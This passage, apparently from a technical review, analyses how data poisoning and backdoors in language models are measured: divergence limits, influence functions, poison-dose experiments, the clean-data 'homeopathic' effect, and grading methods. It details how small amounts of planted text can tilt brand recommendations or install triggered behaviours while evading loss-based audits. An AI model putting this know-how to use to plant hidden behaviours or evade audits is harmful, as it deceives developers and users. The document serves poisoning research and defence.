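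0.5 ln(0.5/0.55) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) = 0.005 nats

Spread over 200 tokens, this 0.005-nat rise is 0.000025 nats per token, which raises perplexity by 0.0025%. Yet five million answers recommend a different brand. Pinsker's inequality limits the share of changed answers to √(0.005/2) = 5.0%, almost exactly the true share, so the limit is nearly tight for small shifts around an even split.

Suppose an auditor knows only that the divergence is below 0.001 nats per token. That allows 0.2 nats per 200-token answer, so up to √(0.2/2), or about 32%, of answers could have changed. A single choice between two brands can come close to this limit, since raising one brand's share from 50% to just under 79% produces a divergence of 0.2 nats. To guarantee that fewer than 1% of such answers have changed, the auditor would have to show a divergence below a millionth of a nat per token.

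Ordinary variation between training runs is far larger than that. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter model several times. Runs that differed only in their random starting parameters had losses 0.0111 nats apart on average, and runs that differed only in data order were 0.0162 nats apart. These figures come from smoothed training loss over most of the run, so differences in final test loss could be smaller.

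The final losses in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied by a similar amount. Five 300-million-parameter models, trained on 200 million tokens with different starting parameters and data orders, had final losses with a standard deviation of 0.0082 nats. That is more than 300 times the rise in loss that the brand tilt would cause, even on a test made up entirely of brand recommendations. Detecting the tilt by averaging the loss over repeated runs would take more than 800,000 runs with the tilt and as many without it.

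Using the same random seeds for the clean and poisoned models helps, though probably not enough. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the starting parameters and data order the same but changed the learning rate and the size of the parameters in a way that should barely affect the loss. The runs' losses still differed by 0.0018 to 0.0026 nats, at least 70 times the increase caused by the tilt. Nobody seems to have measured how closely two runs agree when the only difference is a few replaced documents.

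Most developers of very large models can't afford many repeated runs. The largest models in *PolyPythias*, a public collection of 45 repeated training runs by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), have 410 million parameters. The runs were mostly very consistent but included some outliers, so comparing a corrupted model with a single clean one could be very misleading if the clean model happened to be an outlier.

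Similar loss doesn't guarantee similar behaviour, even when no training data is poisoned. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight runs of 1.3-billion-parameter models, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was fairly stable across runs, but accuracy on several benchmarks varied greatly, even between runs that differed only in their starting parameters.

### Evidence from compressed models

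Engineers who compress language models face a closely related problem. They make a copy of a model that takes less memory or compute to run, for instance by rounding its parameters, and want to know how many of its answers will change. They can measure the KL divergence between the two models directly, so their experiments show how many answers change in practice at a given divergence. How far these results apply to poisoning is uncertain, because nobody chooses compression errors to serve a purpose.

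Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, made 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text and counted how often their most probable next tokens differed. For a given model and kind of text, the share of tokens that differed grew roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, as the shift in answers did in the bell-curve example.

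The constant of proportionality ranged from 0.130 to 0.565, depending on the model and the text. At a divergence of 0.001 nats per token, the most probable token would therefore change at 0.4% to 1.8% of positions, or about one to four times in a 200-token answer. If the system always writes the most probable token, a single change can alter the rest of the answer. Many of these changes would be harmless, such as "large" replacing "big".

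Much of the variation in the constant arises because researchers average the divergence over tokens before taking the square root. The same average divergence changes more decisions when it is spread evenly than when a few tokens account for most of it. Suppose the divergence over 1,000 answers adds up to 10 nats. Pinsker's inequality allows up to 71 changed answers if each answer contributes 0.01 nats, but only seven if ten answers contribute 1 nat each.

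Felicio recommends using total variation instead, because the share of changed tokens was usually close to it (the median ratio was 1.05) without any fitted constant. An auditor with both models can compute it from the same probabilities as the KL divergence. For the brand tilt, total variation would be five percentage points at the token that names the brand, though averaging over all 200 tokens would again dilute it.

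No measure of distance shows whether the changes are for the better or the worse. Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, tested 28 compressed versions of one model and 41 of another on tasks such as coding and mathematics. If a compressed model and the original differ in correctness on V out of N questions, and a fraction f of those differences are improvements, then

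change in score = V(2f − 1)/N

If 60 results change on a test of 1,000 questions, the score stays the same when half are improvements and falls by 6 percentage points when none are. Among the versions closest to the original, KL divergence correlated with the number of changed results strongly for one model (rank correlation 0.94) and moderately for the other (0.55). It had almost no correlation with the overall score for the first model (0.00) and at most a weak one for the second (−0.24), and perplexity did no better.

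These results are a little less striking than they look. The groups contained only 17 and 16 versions, and the researchers set each group's boundary at a divergence below which the correlation was no longer statistically significant. The researchers also work for ByteShape, a company that made some of the compressed models tested. But the formula is exact when each answer is scored as either right or wrong, and it also applies to poisoning. Compression pushes close decisions both ways about equally often, so many of its effects cancel out. An attacker wants all the changes to go the same way, in which case the same divergence can do much more damage.

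### Measuring loss on particular text

General loss can also miss a fairly strong attack. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studied poisoned contributions to fine-tuning data that make a model more likely to reveal other people's contributions. The poison clearly increased this leakage in most of the experiments, but perplexity mostly stayed the same and otherwise fell very slightly. The paper reports perplexity to two decimal places, which at values around 1.4 can't show changes much smaller than 0.004 nats per token, so the test could have missed a small rise. Even a more precise test could not have revealed the leak, because ordinary test text doesn't prompt the model for its training data.

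An auditor who suspects a specific change can detect it more easily by scoring only the text it would affect. The table uses the earlier example of the brand that rises from 50% to 55%, on the assumption that brand recommendations make up one token in 1,000 of the general test text.

| What the auditor scores | Change from the clean model (nats) |
|---|---|
| All test text, per token | 0.000000025 |
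| Recommendations of either brand, per token | 0.000025 |
| Only the token that names the brand | 0.005 |
| That token, only where the text names the rival brand | 0.105 |
| Gap between the two brands' log probabilities | 0.201 |

Scoring the two brands separately gives the biggest improvement. The poisoned model's loss is 0.105 nats higher where the text names the rival and 0.095 nats lower where it names the attacker's brand. A balanced test averages these differences, which nearly cancel, leaving a rise of 0.005 nats. The gap between them is 0.2 nats, and it also shrinks more slowly than the average as the effect weakens. If the tilt were halved to 2.5 percentage points, the average rise would fall to a quarter, or 0.00125 nats, but the gap would only halve, to 0.1 nats.

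The gap is ln p(attacker's brand) − ln p(rival brand). For facts, an auditor would compare a true answer with a false one, as Tian and Rizoiu did with capital cities. The gap can reveal damage before the model gives any wrong answers, but it doesn't show how often the model will give them. If both answers have a probability of around one in a million, even a large change in the gap will make no practical difference.

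An auditor who doesn't know which topic was poisoned can divide the test text into many groups and look for the one with the largest excess loss. If poison raises the loss by 0.05 nats in one of 1,000 equal groups and leaves the others unchanged, the average rises by only 0.00005 nats. But the largest of many noisy measurements is usually large by chance. Among 1,000 unaffected groups with independent, normally distributed errors, the largest will typically be about 3.2 standard errors above zero. Comparing two clean models in the same way would show how large the highest excess loss tends to be without poison.

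Each measure requires the auditor to know or have something beforehand:

| Measure | What the auditor needs in advance |
|---|---|
| Loss on general text | A clean model |
| Loss on a suspected topic | A clean model and the topic |
| Loss on the worst-affected group | A clean model and a way of dividing text that keeps the affected passages together |
| Gap between a true and a false answer | A clean model, the question and both answers |
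| Influence functions | The training data, the model's parameters and the predictions to investigate |

All these measures also require access to the model's probabilities. Furukawa and Oprea note that commercial models often provide only the generated text, so an outsider may have to count answers instead.

### Influence functions

Influence functions work in the other direction, from a suspicious prediction back to the training data. They estimate how much each training example changed the prediction, without retraining the model, and they don't need a matched clean model. For a training example z and a test example t, the standard estimate is

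influence of z on t ≈ (1/n) ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, H is the curvature of the training loss, and the gradient ∇L measures how an example's loss changes with each of the model's parameters. As in the previous section, removing z would shift the parameters by about H⁻¹∇L(z)/n. Multiplying that shift by ∇L(t) gives the approximate change in the test example's loss.

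The method often overlooks effective poison. In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) trained image classifiers to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 photographs, to which they added 150 images of a handwritten zero, all labelled "aeroplane". Classifiers trained without the zeros labelled such images almost at random, while those trained with them always answered "aeroplane". The 150 images clearly caused this change, so a good method should have ranked them first.

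Hammoudeh and Lowd scored each ranking by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.015 for a random one. Influence functions scored 0.029. TracInCP, which compares gradients at several points during training instead of only at the end, scored 0.309.

This happens because an example's gradient shrinks along with its loss. In a two-class model of this kind, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the example's label. If p is 0.9999 for a poisoned image and 0.5 for a difficult photograph, the photograph gets 5,000 times as much weight, other things being equal. The poisoned images have a low loss because there are 150 of them and each helps the model learn the others. Removing one would change almost nothing, so its estimated influence is tiny, but removing all of them would change the prediction.

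The correction divides each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. It raised influence functions to 0.215 and TracInCP to 0.977, averaged over 30 trials. The corrected influence functions still performed poorly, presumably because they use only the finished model, in which the poison's loss is already very low. TracInCP also uses earlier versions of the model, from before it had fully learned the poison.

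Corrected TracInCP takes a lot of computation because it needs a gradient for every training example at every saved stage of training. Hammoudeh and Lowd's method can search for an attack's target, but only among predictions the auditor has chosen to examine. It flags a prediction when an unusual number of training examples have a very strong influence on it. They argue that an attacker who can add only a few examples must make each one highly influential. This argument fits attacks on one or a few predictions well.

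A diffuse effect may not leave that pattern. If thousands of planted passages each slightly shift thousands of ordinary answers, no single passage needs to have much influence on any one answer. An auditor could add up the influence of all documents from one source on all answers about one brand, but would first have to suspect both the source and the brand.

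## Backdoors and the amount of poison they need

A backdoor is easier to measure than a diffuse effect if the tester knows the trigger. The tester adds the trigger to a set of prompts, counts the bad answers, and compares that with the count for the same prompts without the trigger. It's harder to say how much poison a backdoor needs. Researchers have tied a backdoor's strength to the number of poisoned examples, their share of the training data, and the clean data around them. They disagree partly because some experiments changed two of these at once.

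### Attack success rate

The attack success rate on prompts with the trigger can mislead on its own, because some models also show the planted behaviour without the trigger. *ToxScreen* (2026), a paper on detecting poisoned models, covers backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests. In models with 8 and 12 billion parameters, the rate was 72% to 82% with the trigger and 23% to 45% without it, so the trigger added between 27 and 59 percentage points. A developer would probably not release a model that failed this often without the trigger.

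Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonBench*, a set of poisoning tests, compare the poisoned model with a matched clean one. If f is the share of answers that contain the planted content, then

attack success = f(poisoned model, with trigger) − f(clean model)

stealth = 1 − |f(poisoned model, without trigger) − f(clean model)|

Suppose a clean model mentions a brand in 2% of its answers, and a poisoned model mentions it in 62% with the trigger and 3% without. Attack success is then 60 percentage points and stealth is 99%. A careful tester also gives the trigger to the clean model, since an odd string can change any model's answers, and tries similar strings on the poisoned model to see how exact the trigger must be.

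The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a harmful command in agents, which are models that operate a computer. They drew 32 answers to each prompt and counted the attack as successful if any answer contained the command. Their largest model scored 92.7%. If every answer had the same chance p of containing the command, then 1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927, which gives a p of 7.9%. Prompts differ, so the average chance per answer is probably higher, but it could be far below 92.7%.

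In the formula N × f × Δ for extra bad answers, the attack success rate supplies only Δ, the effect on affected prompts. It doesn't measure how often the trigger occurs in use. Hu and colleagues tested one trigger that never occurs in ordinary text and another that some users' own requests would contain. The second trigger had the higher success rate, and it would also come up without further effort by the attacker. The success rate also doesn't measure how severe the behaviour is, since a page of gibberish and a harmful command on someone's computer each count as one success.

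Average scores on ordinary prompts don't reveal a backdoor because those prompts don't contain the trigger. If a trigger occurs in one prompt per million, a benchmark of 10,000 questions has about a 1% chance of including it. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

### The experiment with 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran the largest published test of poison dose in pretraining, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through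 the data and ran every setting with three random seeds. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text.

The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after the trigger. This does little harm, but researchers can measure it in a base model, whereas many worse behaviours show up only after fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the continuations. They judged that a rise of more than 50 meant visibly degraded text.

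These experiments measure perplexity on text that the model itself wrote, whereas the noise experiments measured it on clean text. High perplexity here means that the model is choosing tokens almost at random, which is what the attacker wants, and the same model's loss on clean text may hardly change. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, perplexity stayed below about 30 without the trigger and reached 450 or more with it. A rise from 30 to 450 is 2.7 nats per token, about 90 times the rise in clean-text loss that 20% random noise caused in the GPT-2 experiments.

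The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded at every size with 250. Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The poisoned share was more than 20 times larger for the smallest model than for the largest, with little difference in the outcome.

"Near-constant" is a fair but inexact description. Charts published by Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part, show that with 250 documents, the final rise in perplexity was about 240 for the smallest model and at least 400 for the others. The smallest model therefore had the weakest backdoor despite having the highest poison rate. With 500 documents, all four sizes ended between about 355 and 460. Three doses are too few to locate the threshold precisely, but the training curves narrow the range. The gibberish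 generally appeared after a model had processed between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came in between.

The ideal learner in the previous section suggests why the number of poisoned examples matters much more than their share of the training data. Clean text that never contains the trigger provides no conflicting examples of how to respond to it, so the backdoor's success depends on whether a real model gets enough poisoned examples to learn the pattern.

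### Other behaviours and later training

Souly and colleagues then tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, at poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had processed. But when poison filled much of a batch (the group of examples a model processes before each parameter update), the model needed more poisoned examples, perhaps because it needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. In one poisoned model, accuracy on eight standard benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point.

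Fine-tuning gave similar results. When the researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older commercial model from OpenAI, to switch to German, the success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. This held for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, so the required poison rate fell from between 5% and 9% to less than 0.1%. For n examples in total, of which k are poisoned, they fitted the formula

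attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^k)

As k grows, the exponent 0.9^k shrinks towards 0 and the success rate approaches 100%. According to the formula, a dataset 100 times larger needs only about 17% more poisoned examples to reach 80% success. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit their data. The learning rate mattered far more than the amount of clean data. Reducing the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

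They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The original model scored 95% on 100 easy science questions. One poisoned model scored 75%, but a model fine-tuned without poison scored only 50%.

The researchers acknowledge that they tested only simple behaviours in models of at most 13 billion parameters, and did not show that a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic fine-tuning. Further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor slowly, and training that directly contradicted it worked much faster. Between 50 and 100 German questions with English answers greatly reduced the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training cut it almost to zero in Pythia.

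Hu and colleagues have since shown that a backdoor can survive a full course of clean fine-tuning, though their main experiments used much more poison. They poisoned 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or 100 million tokens, about 240 times the amount in 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents. Their lowest rate, 0.0005%, came to 500,000 tokens, close to the amount in those documents. At that rate, the largest model still produced the harmful command on some prompts, but this is a much weaker result than reliably producing gibberish.

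The number of poisoned examples needed therefore depends heavily on the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that planted hidden actions in a model with 4 billion parameters. A backdoor counted as installed if its success rate reached 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that threshold, even when poison made up nearly half the data, and success became common at about 1,000. Clean data helped keep the behaviour hidden. When there was at least as much clean data as poison, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors appeared on no more than 2% of prompts without the trigger.

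### Poison rate in preference data

Fu and colleagues described dose by the poison rate instead. They altered between 0.01% and 5% of a preference dataset so that the preferred answers to prompts with the trigger mentioned a chosen brand or political topic. They found that the logarithm of the mention frequency rose roughly in a straight line with the poison rate. For Qwen-1.5-14b, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and the brand Tesla, their fitted line is

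ln f = 153.99r − 7.36

where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r is the poison rate as a fraction. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.7.

| Poison rate | Mention frequency from the formula |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064% |
| 0.01% | 0.065% |
| 0.1% | 0.074% |
| 1% | 0.30% |
| 3% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 140% |

A frequency of 140% is impossible, so the line must be wrong at the top of the range. It also fits poorly at 3%, where poison raised mentions of Tesla by 64.8 percentage points in the main experiment. Fu and colleagues' formula implies that going from no poison to 0.1% raises the frequency by only about a sixth, which is nearly the opposite of their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can have a large effect.

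The result is consistent with the finding that the count matters. Fu and colleagues varied the amount of poison in a dataset of fixed size, so the count and the rate rose together. To separate their effects, they would have to repeat the experiment with datasets of different sizes.

Neither measure predicts attack success well without knowing the model and the trigger. At a poison rate of 3%, average attack success ranged from 0.67 percentage points in one model to 81.9 in another. With the model, brand and poison rate held constant, changing the trigger raised attack success from about 5 points to 97.

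### When clean data makes poison stronger

In all these experiments, clean data either made little difference or restricted the behaviour to prompts with the trigger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which poison had little or no effect until they added clean data. They named the effect after homeopathy, the pseudoscience in which diluting a remedy supposedly makes it stronger.

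Their main experiment relies on an earlier finding called subliminal learning, in which one model acquires another's behaviors from apparently unrelated data. They instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these examples and asked it ordinary questions. The fine-tuned copy never answered in German, whether or not the prompt mentioned Michael.

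Next they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. The newly trained model answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. The extra training time doesn't explain this, because training on the poison alone for equally long still produced no German. Even 20 times as much poison, with no clean data, produced German at most 4.0% of the time.

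Another experiment kept the dataset at 30,000 examples and varied the poison rate. The share of German answers was 0% with no poison, peaked at 58.7% with a 30% poison rate, and fell back to 0% at 100%. Over most of that range, the backdoor weakened as the poison rate rose.

The same pattern appeared in quite different settings. The rates in the table are for tests with the trigger present.

| Behaviour | Poison alone | With clean data |
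|---|---|---|
| Answering in German (5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples) | 0% | 72.0% |
| Writing like someone from the 19th century, after training on obsolete bird names (600 and 20,000) | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Giving harmful or hostile answers, after training on examples of cheating on tasks (970 examples in total, 20% poisoned in the mixture) | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Misreading handwritten digits as 7 (500 and 9,000) | 9.8% | 60.5% |

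The increase for harmful answers is fairly small, but the mixture contained only a fifth as many poisoned examples as the all-poison dataset. The digit experiment used a small image classifier, so the effect isn't limited to language models. Its trigger was a white patch, and the table gives the rate for digits that never carried it during training.

Clean data had the strongest effect when it differed from the poison only in the trigger and the behaviour. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. In the digit experiment, adding more of the digits that were never poisoned lowered the error rate to 6.2%.

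### The regression model

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), so the poisoned examples alone don't show which one is linked to German. The task makes up much more of the prompt than the name does, so it is easiest for training to link German to the task. The trained model then shows little German in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks it to continue a list. Clean examples contain the task without German, which makes the name the better predictor of German.

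Let t be the part of the behaviour that the model ties to the task and g the part it ties to the trigger, with t + g = 1 for a perfect fit to the poison. There are P poisoned and C clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Training minimises

P(1 − t − g)² + qCt² + at² + cg²

The first term is the error on the poison and the second is the error on the clean data. The last two penalise any change from the original model. The constant a is much smaller than c because a change tied to the task is easier to make. At the minimum, the slopes with respect to t and g are both zero, which gives

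P(1 − t − g) = (a + qC)t = cg

Solving for g gives

g = 1 / [1 + c/P + c/(a + qC)]

The researchers chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With those values and q = 1, the formula gives:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Part tied to the trigger (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 3% |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 5,000 | 100,000 | 76% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 6% |

The formula also helps reconcile these results with those of Souly and colleagues. When matching clean data is plentiful, the term c/(a + qC) almost vanishes and g depends only on the poison count. Their experiments probably always had plenty of such data. Even their smallest GPT-3.5 Turbo dataset contained more than 800 ordinary questions with English answers. In the Llama tests, they paired every poisoned example with a harmful request that lacked the trigger and was refused, and varied only the amount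 of unrelated material.

The formula fits the position of the peak less well. For a dataset of fixed size, it puts the peak at a poison rate of √q/(1 + √q), which is 50% for perfectly matched clean data (q = 1). A peak at 30% implies a q of about 0.18, which seems low for clean examples that differ from the poison in little more than the name. But the position of the peak varied between experiments, so the mismatch may not mean much.

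Clarke and colleagues list clearer failures of the formula. It implies that poison alone never works, but 50,000 poisoned examples without clean data taught Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller open model, to answer Michael in German. The formula also doesn't account for batches. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the backdoor once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example. The German effect vanished under a simpler training algorithm.

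It is unclear how common the effect is in practice. The language experiments used two small models, nearly always with a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added parameters. Nobody has tested for the effect in pretraining. With a dataset of risky financial advice, the poison worked well by itself, and the researchers did not find the effect.

### Model size

Larger models learn more from each example, which might make them easier to poison. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, using 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, up to 2% of them harmful. They scored its answers from 0 to 1 before and after fine-tuning, and measured how much the score rose.

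They then estimated how the rise varied with the natural logarithm of the parameter count, allowing for differences between model families and poison rates. The last column is their estimate multiplied by 3.87, the natural logarithm of 72/1.5.

| Behaviour | Slope after five passes through the data | p-value | Implied difference, 1.5 to 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.24 |
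| Bias against a politician | 0.040 | 0.022 | 0.15 |
| Insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year | 0.024 | 0.129 | 0.09 |

Only the insecure code is a backdoor, and its trend wasn't statistically significant. Gemma-2, a model family from Google, seemed to show the opposite trend on the other two behaviours. Without Gemma-2, all three trends were significant after five passes, but removing an exception after seeing the results usually strengthens a trend. Bowen and colleagues also compared each model with its earlier state instead of a matched clean model, so some of the rise could come from fine-tuning in general.

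Other comparisons of finished models have given mixed results. Fu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others. In *ToxScreen*, a backdoor that changed the sentiment of answers worked in models with 1, 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed in those with 7 and 70 billion. These models differ in training data and design as well as size.

The cleanest evidence that model size affects a backdoor's success comes from Hu and colleagues, who trained three models of the same design on the same amount of text and poison. With the ordinary trigger, the success rate was 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. It is unknown whether this trend continues in much larger models. Souly and colleagues found little difference between sizes, but their larger models also trained on more clean text, which could have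 hidden a modest effect. There is no good evidence that being larger protects a model from backdoors.

### Choosing a measure of dose

The number of poisoned examples is the best available measure for a backdoor whose trigger is absent from clean text, and estimates based on the poisoning rate alone can be off by orders of magnitude. But a count from one experiment doesn't carry over to another behaviour, model or learning rate. For preference data, it will remain unclear whether the count or the rate is the better measure until someone varies them separately.

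The poison rate is more useful for measuring a general rise in loss, where poison and clean text affect the same predictions. Researchers don't always calculate it the same way. Halder and colleagues set the amount of poison as a fraction of the clean tokens and then converted it to a share of all tokens, so poison equal to 10% of the clean text is a rate of 9.1%. For poison that shifts a model's opinions on a topic without a trigger, the relevant figure is probably the poisoned share of the text on that topic.

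When the poison doesn't make clear which feature goes with the behaviour, the experimenter has to report the amount of clean data and how closely it resembles the poison, as well as the poison count. Anyone who screens data from an outside supplier could miss a backdoor by fine-tuning a model on the suspect examples alone, even though nothing dilutes them. On Clarke and colleagues' 5,000 number lists, this test would have found no German answers, even with the right name in the prompt. A safer test is to train one model on the suspect examples mixed with the clean data that the developer plans to use, and compare it with a model trained on the clean data alone. This still requires prompts that contain the trigger, which the tester may not know.

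## Small shifts across many ordinary answers

A diffuse effect has no trigger, so a tester has to ask a poisoned model and a matched clean model ordinary questions and compare their answers. Researchers have four main ways of doing this, and the results don't always agree.

| Measure | What the tester supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | A question and two fixed answers | Share of questions on which the attacker's answer gets the higher probability |
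| Rate of mention | Open questions and a list of names | Share of answers that contain a listed name |
| Sentiment score | Answers about the subject | Average rating, from hostile to favourable |
| Grading | Free answers and written criteria | Share of answers that graders call harmful, or an average grade |

### Forced choice and mention counts

In a forced choice, the tester adds up the log probabilities of the tokens in each answer and compares the totals. The model doesn't have to write anything, so the method works on base models and can detect shifts too small to change the text a user sees. But counting how often each answer wins discards the margin. If poisoning moves every comparison by 1 nat in the attacker's favour, the count changes only where the attacker's preferred answer was behind by less than 1 nat.

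A tester can keep the margin by calculating the share of the two answers' combined probability that goes to the attacker's answer. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026), a paper on how models revise their answers, cautions that such a share is only a relative preference between two fixed candidates, and the model may rarely give either. Every extra token also lowers an answer's total probability, which biases the comparison against longer answers. Averaging per token reduces this bias, as does making the two answers the same sentence with the names swapped.

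The answer with the higher probability is often not the one the model would write. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites evidence that this mismatch grows as models get worse at following instructions. Odd phrasing can also distort the comparison. In the linguistic tests of *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026), the larger Gemma 4 models did far better when asked to choose between two sentences than when researchers compared the sentences' probabilities. The suggested reason is that the models would rarely produce such sentences unprompted. A shift of ten percentage points in a forced choice therefore need not mean an equal change in what the model recommends.

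The rate of mention is closer to what users see. The tester asks open questions, such as "Name your favourite car brand", and a program searches the answers for the target's name. But it counts criticism as well as praise, and it misses praise that doesn't use the name. The questions may also be unusual. Few people ask a chatbot for its favourite religion, so a high rate on that question doesn't show how often religion would come up in answers to other questions.

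Testers also need to compare mention rates with those of a matched clean model, because ordinary models already have strong preferences. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) compared nine open models on air travel, restaurants and consumer products, and found little agreement even on the most popular choices. The choice of model affected the results more than the wording of the prompt did. Some preferences are unrelated to quality. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined 29 traits of possible answers, including length, alphabetical order and sound, and found strong, reproducible preferences for or against some of them. A tester who compares models from two different developers could easily mistake such a preference for poisoning.

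### Sentiment scores and graded answers

A sentiment score can detect a change that mention counts miss, for instance when a model still names both brands but now describes one more favorably. The tester gives each answer to a rater, usually another model, and averages the ratings. However, tone is a poor guide to harm, because a wrong drug dose in a neutral sentence gets a neutral score.

Graders can look for harm directly. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reproduces a widely used prompt that asks a model to rate an answer from 0 (completely misaligned with human values) to 100 (perfectly aligned). A second prompt asks for a coherence rating on the same scale. Researchers usually count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence.

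The cut-off matters because model graders tend to give round scores. In one set of 2,100 answers in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the grader gave only ten different alignment scores. More than four fifths of the answers scored 20 or 30, on either side of the cut-off, so a slightly more lenient grader could have produced a very different rate. The researchers therefore switched to the average score. But an average can't distinguish between every answer getting 0.9 points worse and one answer in a hundred dropping from 90 to 0, because both lower it by 0.9 points.

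The direction of a change seems more reliable than its size. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied five cut-offs between 20 and 40 to about 509,000 scored answers. Whichever cut-off the researchers chose, more than 96% of the training runs showed a change in the same direction.

Graders also make outright mistakes. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) compared a model grader with people who rated 320 answers without knowing which experimental condition had produced them. The model flagged 85.1% of the answers that people considered bad, and passed 98.9% of the rest. If the true share of bad answers is p, such a grader will report

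reported share = 0.851p + 0.011(1 − p)

When p is 2.0%, the grader flags 2.78% of answers, and almost two fifths of those are false alarms. When p is 2.1%, it flags 2.86%. Subtracting the clean model's figure from the poisoned model's removes nearly all the false alarms and leaves 84% of the true difference. This works only if the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on both models. For example, if poison also made answers shorter and this raised the false-alarm rate from 1.1% to 1.2%, the flagged share would rise by about 0.1 percentage points without any extra harm.

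### Rival companies in pretraining text

Graf and colleagues used forced choice to measure the effect of adding passages that praised one of two rival companies to pretraining data. For each of their three pairs of rivals, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favoured one company for reasons such as safety or cost. They put 40 into the training data, repeated as often as the poison rate required, and kept 20 for testing. The models had between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter. They were then fine-tuned on ordinary chat and safety data without poison, a step known as instruction tuning.

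In the smallest model, preference for the attacker's company rose from 55.3% without poison to 73.9% at the highest poison rate. The table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points.

| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison | 0.1% poison, after fine-tuning | Share of effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
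| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the tilt, especially in the two largest models. This is mildly reassuring, since commercial models are much larger. But the figures after fine-tuning are noisy. In the largest model, 0.01% poison left a tilt of 3.3 points, while ten times as much poison left 2.6. Part of the drop may also come from a change in test format, because Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the same format as its poison and each fine-tuned model in its chat format.

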